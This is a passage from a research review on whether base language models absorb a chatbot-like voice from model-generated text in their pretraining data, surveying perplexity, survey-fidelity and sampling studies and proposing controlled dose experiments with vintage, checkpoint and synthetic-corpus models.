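Kang and colleagues describe the base models' results as "near-parity", which is generous. The base models assigned their own replies 1.2 to 1.6 times the perplexity of people's replies on Reddit, and 1.4 to 2.5 times on the two chat collections. Most post-trained models were much further from parity, in the opposite direction. On Reddit, the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B assigned people's replies 12 times the perplexity of its own, and the post-trained Qwen3 14B assigned them 26 times. The post-trained Llama and Mistral models were exceptions on WildChat, where they too assigned higher perplexity to their own replies than to people's.

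The difference within the Qwen pairs is too large to dismiss, and contamination can't have caused it. The prompts could explain part of it, since the base models received only the conversation, while the post-trained models were instructed to continue it as the user.

The base models' results alone are weaker evidence. One might take near-equal perplexities as a sign that a model learned from human text, but a perfect predictor of a mixed corpus can produce them too. Suppose that 10% of the replies in such contexts are generated, that replies average 20 tokens, and that human replies have a perplexity of 13 and chatbot replies a perplexity of 3. These perplexities are close to the Reddit results for Qwen2.5 14B. The generated text adds at most 0.15 bits to the predictor's loss over a whole human reply, which raises the perplexity from 13 to at most 13.1. Of the predictor's own replies, nine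 tenths read like a person's and one tenth like a chatbot's, so their perplexity is about

$$13^{0.9} \times 3^{0.1} \approx 11.2.$$

These two numbers are closer together than those of any base model in the Reddit test. As the test conversations become more like the human-written part of the corpus, a smaller share of the text in those contexts is model-generated, and the predictor comes closer to parity.

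A generated share of 50% would be easier to notice, because it would lower the perplexity of the predictor's own replies to about 6. But in a real model, the errors that Cao and colleagues describe accumulate and raise that perplexity. The two effects can partly cancel, so a result near parity doesn't put a tight upper limit on the generated share.

In the trip-planning conversations, the four Qwen base models predicted their own replies more easily than people's, while the Llama and Mistral base models did not. The instruction data in Qwen's pretraining could cause this pattern. But the test had only 306 contexts, and the prompt listed the user's goals, so a model that copied from the list would also write predictable replies.

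Other measures support the difference between base and post-trained versions of the same model. Out of eight replies to the same Reddit thread, base models produced the equivalent of 6.2 to 6.5 distinct meanings by the Vendi score, and post-trained models produced 3.3 to 5.1. On Reddit, the base models had MAUVE scores of 0.96 to 0.97, and the post-trained models 0.41 to 0.90. The base models' advantage was less consistent on the booking conversations, where the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.75 and its base version 0.71.

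### Questions that divide people

Results from survey-style tests are more mixed. For *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human responses to items such as opinion polls, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They tested 45 models, including base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Their score is based on total variation distance, with 100 meaning a perfect match with the human responses and 0 meaning no better than giving every option the same probability.

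Across 13 pairs, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and the base models scored higher when the normalised entropy of the human answers was above about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 means a split of about 76% to 24%.

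The correlation between entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.94. Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by entropy before plotting them, so the nearly straight line in their plot describes group averages. Their regression on individual questions, which also accounted for the model and the dataset, explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

They attribute the pattern to the training objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for covering every answer people give, whereas reinforcement learning on human preferences rewards good answers, so a model can do well by concentrating on one of them.

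Part of the base models' advantage may come from giving spread-out answers whatever the question, which helps on divisive questions. A model that always gave every option the same probability would differ from people by 0.05 on a question that splits them 55% to 45%, and by 0.45 on one that splits them 95% to 5%. It would look good on divisive questions even though its answers contained no information about people. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9 overall, and Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2, so most of the base models did capture something about human answers.

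Large models scored better overall after post-training. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6 and Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 16.6, while the smaller OLMo 2 7B fell from 2.6 to −21.4. The post-trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of all the models, 40.8.

However, Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently, reading base models' answers from token probabilities but asking post-trained models to state percentages. When they read token probabilities from post-trained models as well, the scores were much lower, often far below zero. They estimate that post-training lowered scores 1.7 points by making answers less varied and raised them 6.5 points in other ways, such as by improving instruction-following. Some of that gain may come from the change in method.

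Contamination probably made the differences between the versions look smaller. The prompt described the base models as "a group of individuals" with certain characteristics and included an instruction to answer with one of the listed options. People rarely write documents like that, but instruction data is full of similar instructions, so the generated share $w(x)$ in this context could be high. A base model that had learned from such data would give more of an assistant's answers, which would lower its fidelity on divisive questions and might raise it on questions with a consensus. A base model with a cleaner corpus might therefore have had a larger advantage on divisive questions.

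### Sampling from a stated distribution

When human answers are the reference, researchers rarely know the exact distribution a model should produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by stating the distribution in the prompt. They asked for one random draw at a time, for example with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, and collected 200 draws for each of five distributions.

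The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from the targets. The post-trained versions had distances of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. Sampling error alone would produce roughly 0.03 to 0.06, so the base models weren't reliable samplers either.

In this comparison, the prompts for the base models included three worked examples, and those for the post-trained models included none. A second experiment removed that difference. For Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, the researchers subtracted the base model's parameters from those of a post-trained version. They then added a fraction of the resulting update to the base model and tested each blend with the same prompt.

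| Fraction of the update applied | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: distance from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2: distance from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2: probability of top answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

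For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459 as the update grew from zero to full size. The rise was smaller for OLMo 2, whose update covered only the first stage of post-training. The pretraining corpus, architecture and prompt were the same throughout each row, so none of them can explain the trend.

No training run passed through the blends, and any large change to the parameters might spoil a model's sampling. Jang and colleagues control for this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model and trained on trillions of further tokens that weren't instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in that comparison.

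The experiment is less informative about fidelity to people. A perfect predictor of human text wouldn't necessarily match a distribution requested in a prompt, because people asked to choose at random don't choose evenly either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining rewards predicting observed text, not following a requested distribution. A base model's distance of 0.2 therefore doesn't measure how badly it predicts its corpus.

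Results from the separate stages of OLMo 2's post-training are more relevant to the dispute about base models. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, but on example dialogues instead of documents. About 40% of the total increase came at this stage, so a model can apparently lose variety when only its training text changes.

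Fine-tuning can also improve fidelity. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, mostly post-trained ones, on random draws from mathematical distributions. They used two methods, one of which was training with the ordinary prediction loss, and both typically cut the error on unfamiliar distributions to between a half and a quarter of its original level. If the choice of training text has this much influence, instruction dialogues added in mid-training could make a base model's outputs less varied before its release. The gap between the base and post-trained versions would then be smaller than the total effect of the dialogues.

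Jang and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the way a tester asks. When they had Llama 3.1 8B list twenty draws in a single reply, the base version came within 0.17 of every target and the post-trained version within 0.10. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, GPT-4o's answers were 0.22 from the public's when it stated the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person at a time. Stating percentages in SimBench may have helped the post-trained models in the same way.

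### Base models from different years

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used the same measure for the base and post-trained versions of a model and also compared successive generations. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and calculated each model's log-loss on the participants' responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't.

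Post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models predicted people's responses worse than the base versions in almost every pair, and the result held across prompt formats. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain them, because becoming more certain of the same answers wouldn't change a model's top choice, and the post-trained models' top choices matched people's responses less often.

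Qwen base models predicted people better with each generation, while Alibaba increased its use of generated text. The improvement doesn't show that the generated text was harmless or even helpful, because the corpus also grew about fivefold between Qwen2 and Qwen3, and other parts of the training changed. Some of the older experiments may also be in the newer corpora.

The test was also poorly suited to detecting contamination. Each transcript covers a whole session, so for most responses the model can see the same person's earlier answers. Those answers should make it unlikely that a chatbot wrote the text, bringing $w(x)$ close to zero. Newer base models could therefore do better on these transcripts even while answering a survey question on its own more like an assistant.

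The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models widened from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If the growing amount of generated text had made the base models more like the tuned ones, the gap should have narrowed, so contamination is an unlikely cause. Binz and colleagues attribute the widening to changes in post-training. That is plausible, but the trend compares models pretrained on different corpora, so it lacks the control that a shared corpus provides within each pair.

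Trends among released chatbots are even harder to interpret. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how conventional models' one-word answers are and found that they became more conventional with successive releases from six major developers. The trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how surprising the answers were. Contamination is a plausible cause, but training after the base model can also change the score greatly by itself. Two DeepSeek models were built on the same base, yet one was conformist and the other was among the most unconventional in the study.

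*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested models on problems for which researchers can calculate the ideal prediction. Fidelity did not improve across two years of leading models, and the oldest model scored highest, but these models differed in much more than their training data.

The age of the reference text would matter even among models that differed only in their data. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930, a vintage base model with 13 billion parameters, got the best likelihood scores in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on the longer answers because they assigned modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic wording. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on period text improved its results considerably.

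The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with recent models. A base model trained mostly on text from 2025 may predict Reddit threads from the 2010s worse than an older model does because people now write about different things in different words. A tester could mistake this for contamination. Using newer human text as the reference would reduce this problem, but people may have written some of that text with a chatbot.

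Comparing otherwise similar base models by data cutoff, the date of the newest text in their corpora, would be more useful than comparing them by release date. None of these studies reports fidelity by cutoff, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The Qwen results come closest, but they are ordered by model generation.

Cutoffs are also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates developers state with estimates from tests of the models, and the two can rank models differently by recency. Cohere gives July 2024 for Command R+ and Anthropic gives August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, which would give Command R+ the later cutoff. The tests found breaks in May 2022 and February 2023 for Command R+, and in April and August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus. Several models have two such breaks, perhaps because their corpora contain much less text from the last months before the cutoff.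 The stated date for such a model could suggest far more exposure to recent web pages than the model had.

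## Comparisons that separate the data from architecture and objective

Base models with different release dates or stated cutoffs differ in architecture, scale and training recipe as well as in corpus. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers need models that differ in their corpora and in as little else as possible. A few such sets of models exist, but nobody seems to have used them to test for a persona.

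### A vintage model and its modern twin

The surest way to keep chatbot text out of a corpus is to use documents much older than chatbots. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930-13b, a 13-billion-parameter base model, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", talkie-web-13b, on the same number of tokens from FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages.

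The twin models have the same architecture, amount of training compute and next-token prediction objective. If their voices differ more than those of two models trained with the same recipe, the difference must come from the corpora. Pythia and LLaMA 1 were also trained on text that predates ChatGPT, but newer models differ from them in much more than data.

The two corpora have almost nothing in common. FineWeb contains forum answers, product reviews and how-to pages, and people wrote most of them. If talkie-web sounded more like a helpful adviser than talkie-1930, it could have learned this from human advice on the web, from human writing about AI, or from chatbot output. Comparing the two models tests the effect of the whole corpus, and generated text is only a small part of the difference between the corpora.

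Model-generated text may be a very small part of FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, with no text from other sources. Later releases include crawls up to June 2025. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, a sample spread evenly over the crawls from 2013 to June 2025 would contain about 1% generated pages, or somewhat more for English. The twin's developers also added no synthetic text or instruction data.

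FineWeb's filters can't be relied on to remove machine-generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a FineWeb page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. A simple program had strung the words together, and one sentence put the Red Sox "against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 0.985 confidence. Fluent chatbot prose should pass such a filter even more easily.

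On average, talkie-1930 also scored lower than its twin, talkie-web, on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text.

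In controlled experiments on pre-1931 texts, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. Models trained with equal computation can therefore differ in approximation error. The transcription errors are also part of the corpus distribution, so a good predictor will reproduce some of them, and a diversity score could count the garbled words as variety. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they insert modern facts into old documents, which would put generated text back into the corpus.

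Some later text got into the corpus despite a filter for anachronistic phrases. The model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Possible sources are documents with the wrong date and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. The later text is a serious problem for tests of forecasting but less serious for tests of voice, because people probably wrote most of those introductions.

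The instruction-tuned version of talkie is a poor choice for these tests because its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and then fine-tuned it on synthetic chats with Claude Opus 4.6. After similar training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles".

### What researchers have done with talkie so far

No study published in 2026 seems to have compared the twins on persona or on fidelity to people. The closest is *Chronologic*, which scored freely written answers as well as likelihoods. Talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a requested decade and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. One likely reason is that its corpus contains more books from later decades. A model can therefore predict its corpus well but still be a poor match for a reference that weights every decade equally.

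*Chronologic* also found that no model fully escaped a style shared by language models. This finding doesn't settle whether chatbot text causes the style. Chatbot text could hardly be the cause if talkie's base version had the style too, but the talkie model that did best on the freely written answers was the instruction-tuned version, which Claude had helped to train. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Varnum and colleagues (2026) studied present-day people by having them predict talkie's moral verdicts on questions from old opinion polls. The study did not use the twin.

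Each twin needs a human reference from its own period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how much worse models predict text written after their training cutoffs. Loss rose from 1.14 to 1.61 bits per byte, or 41%, for talkie's base version and by 42% for a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring talkie on Reddit threads or current survey answers would mostly measure ninety years of change in the language and the world.

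A fairer test would have each twin continue letters, diaries and questions from held-out parts of its own corpus. If talkie-1930 answered in an assistant's voice more often than that voice appears in its corpus, that would be strong evidence for an effect of the architecture or the objective. If only talkie-web answered in that voice, the cause would be something in the web corpus, but comparing the two models couldn't identify it.

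### Two checkpoints of one training run

Arcee AI's Trinity models allow a comparison with most of the corpus held constant. According to the model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, TrueBase and the full base model come from the same run, so they share an architecture, an objective and the first 10 trillion of the full model's 17 trillion tokens.

After that point, the developers lowered the learning rate (annealing), which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They shifted the data mixture towards mathematics, code, science and higher-quality pages, and changed how they shuffled documents. They also trained the model to handle longer texts, using about 117 billion tokens that included instruction-style data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Base* confirms that the full base model includes the annealing and the long-text training.

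The full base model is also more capable, as the scores from the model card and from Sirovatka and colleagues show.

| Benchmark | TrueBase | Full base model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 88.1% | 90.1% |
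| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 81.5% | 80.8% |

If the full base model sounded more like an assistant, the instruction data could be the cause. But the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising contexts where its corpus contains assistant-like text.

TrueBase was almost certainly trained on some generated text too. The developers planned a mix of 20 trillion tokens, split into phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. TrueBase had reached only the first phase. The other two phases total 7 trillion tokens, so if the developers used all the synthetic text, at least 1 trillion tokens of it went into the first. If they spread it evenly across the phases, it made up about 40% of the first phase, or about 4 trillion of TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens. An even spread is the better guess, because Sirovatka and colleagues describe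 the phases as the same mixture with more mathematics and code later on.

Arcee AI states that TrueBase contains no instruction data, which may be true if that means collections made for instruction tuning. But the web pages rewritten as questions and answers could teach a model to answer in a chatbot's style. A comparison of the two checkpoints is therefore between a model that has probably learned from a great deal of generated text and a later model that has learned from more of it.

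Because the TrueBase parameters are public, researchers could run a controlled experiment by training two copies further on the same annealing schedule, one with instruction data and the other with human writing on the same subjects. The difference between the copies would isolate the effect of the instruction data. Starting from an OLMo checkpoint saved before mid-training would take less compute than using Trinity, which has about 400 billion parameters.

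### A model trained only on generated text

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, compares three models that differ only in their pretraining data. Each has about 600 million parameters. The first was trained on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. Language models wrote SYNTH from Wikipedia articles and other source pages, mostly as questions, reasoning and answers. The second model was trained on English Wikipedia, and the third on educational PDF documents.

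The SYNTH model could answer multiple-choice questions without post-training. The other two produced no valid answers until the researchers fine-tuned them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. All three had the same architecture, so the SYNTH model must have learned from its pretraining data to answer in the requested format.

Models also learned caution from the corpus. The researchers designed a fifth of the questions so that the right response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise a model would learn to answer every question confidently. A larger model trained on SYNTH declined to answer questions on about 67% of the Wikipedia subjects missing from its corpus, while a web-trained chat model with about as many active parameters declined on 7%. Someone who didn't know about the corpus could take this caution for part of the model's character.

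The researchers measured accuracy, not voice or agreement with people, and a corpus written entirely by models is an extreme case. The comparison also confounds authorship with format. Wikipedia articles and PDF documents are mostly continuous prose, so the SYNTH model may have learned to answer questions from its corpus's question-and-answer layout. Millions of human-written exam papers might have had the same effect.

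### One recipe for each crawl year

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and settings. They divided FineWeb-Edu by crawl year, from 2013 to 2024, and trained each model on about 100 billion tokens. They wanted models with no knowledge of later events for research on stock prices, and they did not test persona or fidelity.

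Their benchmarks do include IFEval, which measures how often a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The base models for 2013 to 2022 averaged 15.1%, and the two for 2023 and 2024 averaged 13.4%, so generated web pages apparently did not make these small models better at following instructions. We can infer little from this about tone or opinions, but it fits Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2 learned hardly any chatbot self-description from the web.

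A proper test would check for a break in the trend, because the web was already changing before ChatGPT. HellaSwag scores rose from 48.8% for the 2013 model to 52.7% for the 2022 model and 54.6% for the 2024 model. A tester who compared only the 2013 and 2024 models would attribute the whole rise to whatever changed most recently. The ten earlier models show how much scores vary from year to year without chatbots.

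The crawl year is an imprecise measure of exposure because, as Yan and colleagues point out, a page from a 2015 crawl may date from the 1990s. At the rates from Visokay and colleagues, about 7% of the pages in the 2024 crawls were model-generated. In an ordinary context, that share would move the "yes" answers in the earlier example by only 2.5 percentage points, so a test that used only ordinary contexts could easily miss the effect amid the variation between training runs. In a context 21 times as common in generated text as in human-written text, the same share would move those answers by 21 points.

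People also wrote far more about chatbots after 2022, so the human and generated parts of the corpus changed at the same time, and dividing it by date cannot separate the two changes.

### Removing generated text from a corpus

Filtering is a more direct approach. Researchers would train one model on a recent corpus and another on a copy without the pages that a detector flags. They would replace each removed page with an unflagged one of similar length and subject, since otherwise the filtered corpus would be smaller and cover different topics.

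*DACTYL* (2025) cites two detectors that caught at least 99% of generated texts on a benchmark while flagging 5% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 pages were generated, such a detector would remove at least 99 generated pages and 45 human ones. Nearly a third of the removed pages would be human, even though the detector performed far better than those tested on actual web pages.

But the detector makes more mistakes on some kinds of human writing than on others. Suppose formal prose makes up 10% of the human pages, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of it but about 3% of the rest, for the same overall rate of 5%. Filtering then reduces the share of formal prose from 10% to 8.4%. Official and academic writers often explain things patiently, as chatbots do, so a model trained on the filtered data might sound less like an assistant even if the generated text had no effect.

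A detector used to remove generated text will also remove some human writing by mistake, and a placebo test can measure the effect of that loss. Researchers would run the same detector on a crawl from before 2022, where nearly every flagged page is a mistake, and train models with and without the flagged pages. Any difference between these two models comes from the loss of human writing. Subtracting it from the difference between models trained on the recent corpus with and without its flagged pages gives an estimate of the effect of generated text. The subtraction is only valid if the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on old and new pages. It may not if page templates have changed, because templates seem to trigger some detectors.

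Model-generated pages that go undetected bias the estimate in the other direction. They are likely to be the ones that sound least like a chatbot or that a person has edited. Because these pages remain in both versions of the corpus, the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

### Adding generated text in known amounts

Researchers can avoid the need for a detector for generated text by starting with human text from before 2022 and replacing a chosen share of it with generated text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues did something similar with rephrased web pages, and Tice and colleagues did so with text about AI, but neither group measured how often a model generated text in an assistant's voice.

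The mixture formula gives a precise prediction for such an experiment. The table shows how often a perfect predictor would answer "yes" if, as before, people answer "yes" 60% of the time and chatbots 95%.

| Generated share of the corpus | Diary (0.1 times as likely in generated text) | Ordinary context (equally likely) | Chat-like question (21 times as likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
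| 1% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 66.1% |
| 3% | 60.1% | 61.1% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 70.5% | 91.5% |

On chat-like questions, most of the change comes at small doses, while diaries hardly change. An experiment that skipped from 0% to 30% would not show where the change happens. The first row matters most for the dispute about base models, because a voice already present at a dose of zero cannot come from chatbots.

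The generated text has to be varied. SYNTH reports that giving one large model a rotating set of instructions produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats. A model trained on such a corpus could pick up a habit that it would not get from the mixed output of many chatbots on the web. The amounts of rewritten web pages, free-standing articles and chat transcripts also need to be varied separately because, for instance, a rewritten page is more likely than a transcript to keep a human author's opinions.

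Researchers can check the doses before training by counting phrases. In the pretraining corpora that Šekrst searched, "I don't have time" is more common than "I don't have access", while the reverse is true in the post-training collections. By her counts, replacing 10% of Dolma with the OLMo 2 instruction mix would raise the ratio of "access" to "time" from 0.27 to 0.48. If a dose barely changed the ratio, the added text would probably contain little of what makes chatbots recognisable.

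### Scoring a model against two references

All these designs benefit from scoring each model twice, once against held-out text from its own corpus and once against human text from before 2022. For any answer, let $q$ be the model's probability, $p$ the answer's share in the corpus and $h$ its share in human text. Then

$$q - h = (q - p) + (p - h).$$

The gap between a model and people combines the model's own error, which is its difference from its corpus, with the difference between the corpus and people. Suppose a model answers "yes" 88% of the time in a context where the rate is 84.5% in its corpus and 60% among people. Of the 28-point gap between the model and people, 24.5 points come from the corpus and 3.5 from the model. An ordinary fidelity test measures only the total gap, but only the model's 3.5 points could be evidence against the pure-predictor account.

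The share $p$ is hard to measure for a prompt that a tester has invented, because the exact words may not occur anywhere in the corpus. It is easier to use held-out documents from the corpus. The tester cuts each document at a chosen point, has the model continue it, and counts how often the continuations sound like an assistant. A faithful model should match the rate in the documents' real continuations. With 2,000 documents and a true rate of 8%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so an excess of 2 points would be detectable. Short continuations are best, because a model's errors build up as it writes.

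Testers could already measure how far talkie-web's output is from held-out text in its own training corpus. The model trained on 260 billion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, less than 2%, so if its developers drew the sample at random, most of the corpus can serve as held-out text. The corpora for Qwen3 and Llama 3 are private, so outsiders can measure only how far those models' output is from human writing.

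The training data may contain copies of documents from the human reference, which the model would then predict too well. A reference from before 2022 is also a worse match for a model trained on 2025 web pages than for one trained on older pages. Building every corpus from the same old human text, as in the dose experiment, removes this difference.

### A worked design

An experiment with three corpora of 100 billion tokens each, all built from the same pre-2022 crawls, could distinguish contamination from the rival explanations. The first corpus is left unchanged. In the second, chatbot text on the same subjects, from several assistants, replaces 10% of the tokens. In the third, questions and answers written by people, in the same layouts as the chatbot text, replace the same 10%. The third corpus is meant to detect effects of layout, which the SYNTH experiment could not separate from effects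 of authorship.

Two architectures are trained on each corpus, a transformer (the standard design) and a recurrent network, which reads text through a memory of fixed size. Each architecture is trained with two objectives, predicting the next token and filling in hidden tokens, so the three corpora give twelve combinations. Running each combination three times with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At that rate, the 36 runs would take about 72,000 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a well-funded academic group.

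The main measures are how often the model answers "yes" and how often it continues a text the way an assistant would, in chat-like questions and in diaries. Both rates are compared with both references. The researchers would also save checkpoints during training. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer the "yes" question.

| Model | Human corpus, chat-like question | Corpus with chatbot text, chat-like question | Corpus with chatbot text, diary |
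|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60% | 84.5% | 60.4% |
| Predictor with a built-in lean that raises the odds of "yes" by half | 69.2% | 89.1% | 69.6% |
| Weak predictor that ignores the context | 60% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

If contamination is the whole explanation, the results should resemble the first row for every architecture and objective. The model would match held-out text from its own corpus and differ from people only where the corpus does. The third corpus should leave the answers near 60% if the people who wrote its questions and answers have ordinary opinions. If the voice changed as much with human answers as with chatbot answers, the layout or the human writers' helpfulness would be a better explanation than contamination.

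If architecture causes the lean, the results should look like the second row, with the lean present even when the training corpus is purely human. The lean should disappear in the other architecture and remain when only the objective changes. If the objective causes it, the lean should remain in the other architecture and disappear when the objective changes. With next-token prediction, either kind of lean can only be a consistent error of a network that has not reached minimum loss. To distinguish it from ordinary approximation error, the researchers would check whether it points the same way in all three runs and persists with further training. Ordinary errors should vary between runs or shrink as the loss falls.

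Changes during training can be misleading. A model that starts by ignoring the context and gradually learns to recognise it would move from the third row to the first. With the second corpus, its "yes" rate would start at 63.5% on both chat-like questions and diaries, then rise to 84.5% on the questions and fall to 60.4% on the diaries. Someone watching only the rate on chat-like questions might conclude that more thorough optimisation was giving the model a character. Scoring the model against held-out corpus text would show that it was only becoming a better predictor.

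The causes may also combine. If habits spread between similar speakers, as *Story Imprinting* suggests, a model trained on the second corpus could fail the test on its own corpus, just as a model with a built-in bias would. Training on the purely human corpus separates the two cases, because that corpus contains no chatbot text from which a habit could spread.

Counting assistant-like continuations requires a classifier, and one trained to recognise chatbots will also flag some patient human experts. Researchers can measure the rate of such mistakes by running the classifier on the human reference, then subtract it. Model size is a harder problem. Models with 1.3 billion parameters may be too small to form a persona that larger models do form, so a result in the first row would not rule out a lean in a model a hundred times larger. Training models of several sizes on the human corpus would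 show whether a lean begins to appear as size increases. The talkie project could help most with this, because its developers trained vintage and modern models in pairs at a range of smaller scales and plan a vintage model at the level of GPT-3.
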